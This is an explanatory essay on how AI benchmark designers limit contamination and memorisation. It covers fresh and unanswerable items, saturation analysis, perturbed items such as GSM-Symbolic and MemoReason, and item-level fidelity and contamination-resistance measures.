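Careful human work is expensive to repeat. Nick Heiner, an engineer at Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, estimated that a good benchmark for coding agents needs about 1,000 tasks, each taking an engineer 60 hours. Huxiu reports that he put the cost at nearly $15 million to build the set and about $5 million a year to replace the third that goes out of date. Surge AI benefits if people believe good data is expensive. SWE-rebench shows that a designer can collect tasks for far less, but only by giving up most of the human review.

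The training cutoff is also less definite than it sounds, because a developer may state one date for the main body of training text and then train the model further on newer material. Using only items that appeared after the model's release is safer, but no such items exist on release day, when people most want a score. Even a new item can closely resemble older ones in the training data, because contest organisers reuse ideas and programmers make the same kinds of mistake across projects.

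Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. LiveBench changes a sixth of its questions each month, so consecutive editions share about five-sixths of their questions, and editions six months apart may share none. If a model scores 60% in January and its successor scores 65% in July, the successor may be better or the questions may be easier. LiveBench's questions get harder over time by design, so an unchanged score could hide an improvement. Maintainers can measure the change in difficulty by running old models on the new edition, as long as their developers still offer them.

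Al-Lawati and colleagues add that new questions soon end up in training data once they are public. This matters less if the maintainer has already tested the current models and has another batch ready. But a developer who wants to compare this year's model with last year's result will no longer have a clean test.

### Asking questions nobody has answered

A designer can go further and choose items whose answers don't exist yet. In a forecasting item, the model estimates how likely an event is to happen by a certain date, such as a central bank raising interest rates at its next meeting. The answer isn't in any training data, and an agent can't look it up.

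A common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 70% chance gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because outcomes that a good forecaster considers less likely still sometimes happen. The designer therefore needs many questions and has to wait for the answers. If many of the questions depend on the same election or recession, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

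Questions about future events can't be scored until the events happen, and by then newer models may have replaced those that took the test. Asking about past events avoids the wait, but the model's training data may already include the outcomes.

Nobody knows when an unsolved mathematical problem will be answered, and a model's failure to solve one is hard to interpret because the problem may be too hard for anyone. If the model does produce a proof, someone has to check it. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, can do much of the checking when the proof is written in its formal language, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Scientific American reported in 2026 that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

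Even an open problem does not entirely rule out recall, because someone may have solved it in a forgotten paper. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that a proof from the company Axiom Math turned out to be a result its system had found in the literature. The article describes an alternative called First Proof, a test of ten problems that 11 mathematicians contributed from their own current research. Each was a minor theorem of the kind a professor might give a talented graduate student. The mathematicians had unpublished proofs of all ten, so they knew the problems were solvable and could check the answers. AI systems solved some of the problems, but none came close to solving them all.

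Problems of this kind are good for one round of testing. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models can learn it.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Companies began using famous open problems to show what their models could do. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration against the practice, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

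The medallists argue that using problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, though they do not claim that the models cheated or that the results are wrong. In their view, solving problems is a means to understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. They say companies now rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and leave mathematicians to make sense of them.

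Tao had made a related complaint a few days earlier, in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can lead to a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason not to share promising ideas.

Some mathematicians disagreed. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), who also has a Fields Medal, accepted much of the declaration, including that mathematics faces a crisis, but not its ranking of understanding above solving problems. He thinks mathematicians differ in which of the two they care about more, and that this variety has been good for the subject. In *Proofs and Prompts*, M. Levent Doğan pointed out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines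 for producing results efficiently. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand.

These replies do not remove the loss that Tao describes. A designer can replace an ordinary test question once a model solves it, but an open problem may have taken a field decades to find, and the work people would have done on it may have been more valuable than the answer. The declaration is also relevant to what the test measures. A human solution to a famous problem was good evidence of new understanding, but a model might reach one by a very long search that yields few new ideas. This doesn't matter if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to find correct proofs, but if it is meant to measure mathematical insight, someone has to study the proof before marking it.

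### Whether hidden test data makes a benchmark last longer

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all get nearly the same score, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They concluded that expert curation helps a benchmark resist saturation and that hiding the test data does not.

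Their saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best. They divide the gap between the two scores by the random error expected in that gap to get a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. They count 0.7 or more as high.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. They treat a benchmark of n items as though it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Treating it as 100 items gives an expected error of about 4.4 percentage points and an index of 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. Using all 10,000 gives an error of about 0.44 points and an index of almost zero. When they used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed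 in roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band out of five. The order is therefore more dependable than the count of 29. Their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is also partly a result of the formula, because having more items reduces the expected error.

The evidence on secrecy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so even a substantial benefit could easily go unnoticed. The evidence for expert curation is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, but they were also newer on average, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age could explain some of the difference. In a joint analysis of all the factors, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects.

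Even a firm result would not show that secrecy fails to prevent contamination. A private test set can stop models from memorising the items and still become saturated, because the models may improve until they all score 95%. Contamination can also occur without saturation. If one of the top five models has memorised many of the answers, its lead over the others grows and the index falls, which makes the benchmark appear less saturated.

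### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can improve on items they haven't seen. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

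Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Memorised answers probably don't explain a rise this large, because the system has to discover how each game works. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the benchmark a narrower test of adapting to the unfamiliar than it was in March, though the improvement in playing such games would still be real. GPT-6.2 Astra's two results, 30 points apart, also show how much the harness can affect a score when the model and the benchmark stay the same. A designer who relies on unfamiliar items should expect them to become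 easy within a year.

### Items a model can answer but not learn from

Hiding items makes results harder for outsiders to check, and replacing them makes results harder to compare. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose to avoid both problems by publishing a fixed set of items in a form that models can answer but can't learn from.

Their method relies on how the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value", which later tokens use to draw information from earlier ones. The model can cache the question's keys and values so that it doesn't have to process the question again as it writes an answer. Ordinary training, however, requires the tokens themselves, because the model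 learns by predicting each token from those before it.

Al-Lawati and colleagues therefore propose publishing the cache instead of the question, along with the correct answer in plain text and the last token's internal state just before the final layer, which the model needs to begin its answer. This works only if recovering the question from the cache and internal state is impractical, a model gives about the same answer as it would to the text, and other models can use them too.

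The last requirement is difficult because each model has its own internal numbers. The proposal is to encode the questions with one widely used "anchor" model and then translate the numbers for each model under test. In earlier experiments, researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance, which gives some reason to think translation could work. But small translation errors might add up over a long answer and lower a model's score.

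File size is less of a problem. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes with the model Llama 2 7B, but Al-Lawati and colleagues cite compression results that would shrink it to about 350 megabytes.

Secrecy is the weakest part of the proposal. Other researchers have already recovered text from caches, though Al-Lawati and colleagues note that this works much less well on newer designs. It seems easier to load the cache into the anchor model and ask it to repeat the question. This could work if the model can answer questions as well from the cache as from the text, and it should work better the more faithfully the cache preserves the question. A developer might not even need the text, since it could load the cache and train the model to produce the published answer.

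The method could still prevent accidents, because a web crawler that collected the files would find no readable questions in them. An encrypted file with a public key offers the same protection and is much easier to use. Most companies' interfaces accept only text, not caches, so outsiders couldn't run the test on a closed model without the company's help. Al-Lawati and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't suit most tests of agents. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so nobody can compute the whole cache in advance.

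## Changing names, numbers and context in existing items

A good item takes a lot of work to make, so a designer may want to keep using it after it becomes public. Context mutation changes an item's names, numbers, documents or surroundings but keeps the underlying task, so that a remembered answer no longer helps. A program can produce as many new versions as the designer wants. Comparing a model's accuracy on the original and changed versions may also show whether it had memorised the originals, but accuracy can fall for several other reasons.

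### How to change an item

Suppose an item contains this short lease clause:

> Ms Okafor's two-year lease began on 1 July 2021 and ends on 30 June 2023. It renews for another year unless she gives written notice at least 60 days before the end date.

The item asks for the last day on which Ms Okafor can give notice, and the answer is 1 May 2023. To change the item, a designer would take five steps:

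1. Mark what may vary, which here is the tenant's name, the two dates and the notice period.
2. Write rules that keep the clause coherent. The lease has to last exactly two years, the pronoun has to match the name, and the notice period has to be shorter than the lease. The new answer also has to differ from the old one.
3. Have a program pick new values that obey the rules, such as Mr Lindqvist, 1 November 2023, 31 October 2025 and 45 days.
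4. Recompute the answer by subtracting the notice period from the end date, which gives 16 September 2025. Running the same formula on the original values should give 1 May 2023.
5. Ask people to solve some of the new versions without seeing the answers, and look into any disagreement. They might disagree, for example, about whether the day of the notice counts.

A model's wrong answers to the new version can be informative too.

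| Answer to the changed item | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | The model worked it out correctly |
| 1 May 2023 | It recalled the answer to the original item |
| 1 September 2025 | It used the new end date with the original 60 days |
| 15 or 17 September 2025 | It miscounted by a day |

The second answer, 1 May 2023, would be strong evidence of recall, because it falls six months before the new lease begins and cannot be derived from the new clause. An answer of 1 September 2025 is harder to interpret. The model may have recalled the 60 days, or it may have used a notice period that appeared in many other leases in its training data.

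### What each kind of change can reveal

It matters whether a change affects the correct answer. If the designer had changed only the tenant's name, the answer would still be 1 May 2023, and a model that had memorised it would still pass.

| Change | Correct answer | What a lower score may point to |
|---|---|---|
| New names | The same, unless the question asks for a name | Reliance on familiar names |
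| New numbers or dates | Usually different | Recall of the old answer, or weak arithmetic |
| Irrelevant sentences | The same | Trouble ignoring what doesn't matter |
| Options in a new order | The same text under a different letter | Recall of the letter, or a preference for one position |
| New wrong options | The same | Reliance on the old options being easy to rule out |
| Altered facts in a supplied document | Different if the question depends on those facts | Use of background knowledge in place of the document |
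| The same request in another style | The same | Reliance on the original wording, or on details the new wording leaves out |

Designers can combine these changes or go further. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about how models reason in mathematics, also moves a problem's mathematical structure to a different subject and creates versions with no solution. The correct response to an unsolvable version is to say that it has no solution.

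Changes that preserve the answer are the easiest to make, because they don't require recomputing it. They are useful for testing whether a model is consistent. But they are poor tests for memorised answers, because a model that recognises the item can still recite the answer, and one that has never seen the item may fail on the new wording.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template with variables for the names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the questions valid, such as requiring numbers to divide evenly when the answer had to be whole. They generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in total. To catch mistakes, they read ten versions from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models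 had answered correctly.

They tested 25 models, most of them small. The table shows the percentage of questions that five of these models answered correctly, including on a harder variant with an irrelevant clause in each question.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
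| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had little effect on accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals might have been in the models' training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that the models were probably matching patterns from training rather than reasoning.

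### Whether the drop was larger than chance

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the variation between their 50 sets of 100 questions as a sign of fragile reasoning without properly testing whether chance could explain their results. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so most of its scores will fall between 72 and 88. A spread of 15 points over 50 sets is therefore unsurprising.

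The scores on the original questions are uncertain for the same reason. In the post's comparison of each model's two scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. In the published table, the base and chat versions of Gemma 7B have the same average on the new questions, as do the two versions of Llama 3 8B, although the scores within each pair differ on the originals. This looks like a copying error, and it makes one of the three drops and the only rise doubtful.

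The new questions may also have been harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original question, and the answer is between 85 and 200, compared with 14. The post estimated that arithmetic mistakes with this template's larger numbers would by themselves lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, but Llama 3 8B's by only 0.8 points. Phi-3.5-mini's total drop across all the templates was 5.9 points.

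Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Having the result for every question let them account for differences in difficulty between questions, which the earlier analysis could not do. They found a significant change in eight models. They confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight. They found only two models whose results had no explanation besides reliance on patterns from training. They tested no recent models and none with more than 30 billion parameters, so we can infer little about today's leading models from these results.

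Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that it is misleading to treat each question like the toss of a weighted coin, because somebody who understands a school problem will solve it whatever the characters' names are. In their data, models sometimes solved a question and then failed a version with only the names changed. This is a reasonable argument that the models were not perfectly reliable, but it doesn't show that they had memorised the originals, because a model can also be unreliable on questions it has never seen. The evidence for memorisation is considerably weaker than it first appeared, and it applies to some small models from 2024.

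### When an irrelevant clause is not clearly irrelevant

The drop on questions with an irrelevant clause was much larger, and the ICLR post found it significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, generally didn't help.

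*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. Accuracy on the 945 usable questions fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of the questions. On those, each model's accuracy fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

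One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, so a sensible reader would change the total. A clause that passed described a discount for buying at least 50 of an item, which didn't apply because the customer in the question was buying fewer.

GPT-4o was in both experiments and its drop also disappeared, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. Many of the clauses in the first experiment may have been ambiguous too, although nobody outside Apple can check. People normally assume that every detail in a school problem is there for a reason, so subtracting the small kiwis is an understandable mistake. But by filtering out everything ambiguous, the replication may have kept only clauses that are easy to ignore. Ambiguity is also hard to judge consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 did a second check and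 approved 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, although the drop was not significant on its selection either.

Irrelevant text still lowers accuracy on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points across 38 models, 37 of which did worse. The drop was no smaller for models that reason at length before answering. Akimitsu had kept the problems private, so memorised answers are unlikely to have caused the drop. A benchmark designer who saw a 12-point drop on public items could easily mistake it for evidence of contamination. Some of the passages may be more relevant than Akimitsu intended, as in the replication, so it would help to have other economists check them.

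Other changes that preserve the answer seem to cause less trouble. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests at five levels of severity. Golsefid set each test's level by how much the question had actually changed, rather than how much the program had aimed to change it. For each kind of change, Golsefid looked for the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typing errors and new layouts. But all four models fell below the threshold when the question came with instructions that conflicted with the task, such as an order to ignore part of it.

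### Replacing the facts in a document

Many realistic tasks require a model to read a document whose contents it may already partly know. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether such prior knowledge helps. They took 100 factual texts, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They wrote 12 questions for each text, giving 1,200 tasks. They then produced ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and quantities.

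Their procedure follows the same steps as the lease example but needs many more rules. If a text reports 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers have to add up too. Events have to stay in the same order, and a person who lived to 80 can't now live to 800. Tighidet and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to invent pronounceable names and searched the web to make sure the names didn't already exist. A solver program then picked numbers and dates that satisfied all the rules. The researchers also made descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter" vaguer where they would still have identified the real person.

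Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the rules, questions and answers. Fifteen people checked its work and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. This took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. A later audit found 15 questions with subtle problems, which the team fixed before release.

The questions fall into four types. Extractive questions ask for something stated in the text, arithmetic questions require a calculation, temporal questions involve dates or durations, and inference questions require other kinds of reasoning. For each type, every document has one question whose answer changes with the facts, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the text doesn't answer. The table shows the results for the questions whose answers changed.

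| Type of question | Drop in accuracy across nine models, in percentage points | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 1.9 to 9.3 | 6 |
| Arithmetic | 1.4 to 7.2 | 6 |
| Temporal | 2.6 to 15.6 | 5 |
| Inference | 7.4 to 15.7 | 8 |

The largest drop was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. This figure is imprecise because there were 100 questions of each type, and its 95% confidence interval is 6.5 to 24.8 points. When Tighidet and colleagues combined the three types that require reasoning, all nine models had a significant drop of 6.5 to 8.1 points. Over the whole benchmark, including questions whose answers didn't change, the drops were only 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

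When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions. Results were mixed on questions that couldn't be answered from the text. There was weak evidence that when the names were unfamiliar, models were more likely to respond that they couldn't tell, perhaps because they had no background knowledge to draw on.

### Why the drop does not prove recall

Tighidet and colleagues found that the models' wrong answers were rarely right for the original text, which suggests that the models were not reciting what they knew about the real subject. On the reasoning questions, between 1.0% and 3.2% of wrong answers matched the original answer, depending on the model. Keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates might have prompted more recall, but in the four models tested this way the rate was still only about 2% to 3%.

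In one example, the question is how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the creation of its present system of government in 1949. The correct answer is 11. The text is evidently a disguised history of France, for which the years would be 1944 and 1958 and the answer 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both countries.

The published rates probably understate how often models gave the remembered answer. In an appendix, Tighidet and colleagues say they calculated a rate for each question and averaged over all questions, counting zero for any question where the model made no mistakes. The main figures seem to use the same method, since some don't correspond to any whole number of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 325 of the 3,000 fictitious reasoning tasks whose answers had changed, and its published rate was 2.0%. Depending on how the remembered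 answers were spread over the questions, they could make up about 2% to 19% of those failures. Even at the top of that range, most of the failures had some other cause, so the main conclusion holds.

The other cause is unclear. Familiar names might help a model track who did what, or a familiar subject might help it detect errors in its reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues found no clear link with how often a document's names appeared in the training data of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

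MemoReason mainly tests whether familiar facts help, because its questions were new. A model could know all about the Apollo programme without having seen the question or its answer. With a leaked benchmark, the training data may contain the exact question next to the answer, which makes recitation much easier. Models could therefore give the remembered answer far more often on leaked items, so the MemoReason results don't show that recitation is rare on public benchmarks.

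### Rewriting bug reports as chat requests

SWE-bench's items are formal bug reports, but many programmers now ask for help by typing a short message to an assistant in their code editor. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied usage data from a popular chat-based coding agent to see how developers phrase their requests. They then used that style to rewrite the reports in SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript part of another public benchmark, and their own private C# benchmark.

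They concluded that the original wording overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on the private one. These figures appear to be relative. If a model fixed 40% of the bugs from chat requests and 60% from the original reports, the original score would be 50% too high.

Memorisation could explain why the gap is larger on the public benchmarks, since new wording would make memorised reports harder to recognise. OpenAI's finding that Gemini 3 Flash could recite one of these reports from its number alone makes this more plausible. But the benchmarks also differ in programming languages, projects and probably difficulty, any of which could affect the gap. Rewriting the request also leaves the code that the model has to repair unchanged, so a model that knows the project could still recognise the bug and remember the fix.

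Another possibility is that the chat requests leave out information that the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse on office tasks when they shortened the instructions. The problem could be more serious here, because some SWE-bench tests already check for things that aren't in the original report, and a shorter request could leave the model even more to guess.

The rewritten benchmark may still be a better guide for choosing a coding assistant. If developers send brief and incomplete requests, a model that performs badly on them is less useful, whatever the cause. But the designer should then present the lower score as a measure of how well models handle such requests, not as an estimate of contamination.

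### Other reasons for a lower score

A changed item can contain odd details that distract even a model that has memorised nothing. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) automatically replaced names in 99,094 question-and-answer items without coherence rules, mainly to train models to rely on a supplied text. One altered text gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". A model that hesitates over this text may have detected the inconsistency, which is a useful ability in other settings.

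MemoReason's rules prevent such combinations, but an invented name like "Tarvien Molquesp" may still be harder for a model to keep track of than a real one. A mix of real and invented facts seems to be harder still. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details, accuracy was usually lowest with between 50% and 80% of them replaced. It recovered by less than one point when they replaced everything, which could be chance. Designers can avoid this mix by inventing the whole document, though they then lose the comparison with a real one. They can also swap real names for other real names, as GSM-Symbolic did, and see whether accuracy still falls.

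Strange formatting can have a much larger effect. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from AIME, the school mathematics competition, including distorted syntax and text arranged as a visual puzzle. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The problems were public before any of the three models came out, so memorisation alone seems unlikely to explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.6 may have had trouble decoding the text. All the models performed fairly well when the changes replaced words but kept the format.

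Added difficulty is easier to control if the designer looks for it. In the lease example, both versions require counting back across the end of one month. A version that counted back through February in a leap year would be harder, so more models would get it wrong. The designer could exclude such dates or include equally hard ones in both sets. Drawing GSM-Symbolic's new numbers from a range that included the original ones would have helped.

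Broken items are the most serious problem, because they lower the scores of models that do everything right. All 200 of the items that Ju and colleagues sampled passed their automatic checks, but those checks tested only whether the program had made the replacement and whether the text was still a reasonable length. In one of their published examples, the new correct answer is Sri Lanka, but the changed text as printed still names the Maldives, a mismatch that a person would notice immediately. Designers should probably expect to do a lot of manual checking, since people had to correct nearly half of the questions that a strong model drafted for MemoReason.

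Even sound items will produce some apparent failures by chance. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original question but fails the changed one. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each version, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the pairs would be flips even if the change had no effect. In just as many pairs, the model would fail the original and solve the changed version, so a designer should count both. Tighidet and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model failed the fictitious version of 5.5% of the tasks it had solved in the original, but it had failed the original version of only 2.1% of the tasks it solved in the fictitious version. This imbalance is evidence that the familiar versions were easier for it.

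The most useful control is a model that has never seen the original items. If its accuracy falls as much as other models' accuracy, the new versions are harder or broken, and memorisation explains little of the drop. Such a model can be hard to find for a well-known benchmark, but researchers can create similar conditions by training one copy of a model on the original items and keeping another copy that hasn't been trained on them. One comparison of 20 strategies used this method to measure each change's fidelity and contamination resistance. A change has high fidelity if the copy not trained on the items gets the same ones right and wrong as it did before the change, and it resists contamination if the trained copy's results on the changed items are the same as before the training.

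## Testing whether a changed benchmark still measures the same thing

A lower score on changed items doesn't show that the change worked, since the new items may be harder or broken. If a model scores 90% on the original items and 50% on the changed ones, but would have scored 70% on the originals without having seen them, memorisation explains only 20 points of the 40-point drop. The rest is probably because the new items are harder or broken.

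Even simple rewording may lower a score. For *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote 40 school science questions that had never been public and reworded each one twice. Two of the five models scored 8.8 percentage points higher on the originals than on the rewordings. With so few questions, the true gap could be as small as about 1 point or as large as about 17, and the result did not hold up when they scored the models differently.

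A better check is to compare the exposed model's score on the changed items with an unexposed model's score on the originals. Several research teams have treated a match as success, but *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a match isn't enough, because two models can get the same total by solving different items.

### Ten items with the same total

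Suppose a designer has two copies of a model and trains one on ten benchmark items. The designer then changes the items and tests both copies on the original and changed items.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed copy, original items | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Exposed copy, original items | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 9 |
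| Unexposed copy, changed items | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 5 |
| Exposed copy, changed items | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 5 |

The exposed copy's score falls from nine to five, the same as the unexposed copy's score on the originals. Only items 1 and 2 appear in both sets of five correct answers, so the matching totals don't show that the change fully succeeded.

Items 4 and 5 have become too hard for the unexposed copy, or the change has broken them, while items 6 and 7 have become easier. The exposed copy still benefits from the leak on item 8. The unexposed copy solves item 3, but the exposed copy fails it, perhaps because it recites the old answer. These effects cancel out in the total score.

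### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues therefore compare the results item by item. For two sets of results x and y on the same n items, they calculate the share of items whose result differs:

H(x, y) = (number of items on which x and y differ) / n

They then define two measures:

- Fidelity = 1 − H(unexposed model on the original items, unexposed model on the changed items)
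- Contamination resistance = 1 − H(unexposed model on the changed items, exposed model on the changed items)

In the example, the unexposed copy's result changes on items 4, 5, 6 and 7, so fidelity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. On the changed benchmark, the two copies differ on items 3 and 8, so resistance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Without the change, fidelity would be 1 by definition, and resistance would be 0.6 because the exposed copy gains items 6 to 9. The change therefore raises resistance by 0.2 and lowers fidelity by 0.4.

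Fidelity and resistance are each easy to achieve alone. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity, and replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance.

Low fidelity can also be hard to spot, because results on unrelated tests agree on many items by chance. If a model gets 80% on each of two unrelated tests and someone pairs the items at random, the results will match on about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pairs. A fidelity of 0.68 could therefore mean that the new items are unrelated to the old ones.

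### Twenty ways of changing a benchmark

Sun and colleagues began with 14 openly available models and dropped four that at least one of three contamination tests had flagged. The remaining ten had between 3 and 34 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and RepliQA (questions about invented documents).

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply 20 strategies for changing the items. Sixteen, such as adding typing errors, translating the question or combining up to six changes, were supposed to preserve the meaning. In the other four, GPT-4o wrote a new question based on the old item and supplied the answer. The researchers tried those four only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

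They then deliberately contaminated every model by fine-tuning it, or training it further. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 other training examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times, as a developer might do to cheat. Scores on the original items rose in every case, by 0.8 to 92.9 percentage points.

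The table shows average results for the ten models on MMLU.

| Change | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Four changes combined (ITD) | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Six changes combined (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
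| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question about related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| New question about how concepts relate | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Adding typing errors and synonyms left most results unchanged but gave almost no protection. Combining six changes helped a little but greatly reduced fidelity. Only the new questions came close to removing the effect of the leak, but their fidelity was about what unrelated questions might produce.

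None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five datasets. Sun and colleagues made this claim about all 20 strategies in an earlier version of their paper, but the other four, which involve writing new questions, had higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on both datasets where they were tried.

Some of the meaning-preserving strategies helped on some datasets, and with only ten models the test could have missed small improvements on the others. The GSM8K results do look like a real failure, though. Under mild contamination, the six-change combination raised average resistance from 0.748 to 0.762, but only because of one old model, Vicuna 7B. The average for the other nine models fell slightly.

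### How a change can spoil an item

The correct answer to one TruthfulQA question, about the age at which you can vote, is that it depends on the country. The six-change combination added a passage about democracy before the question and made the question about the United States. The answer key still listed "it depends on the country", so the scorer would mark the correct choice, 18, as wrong.

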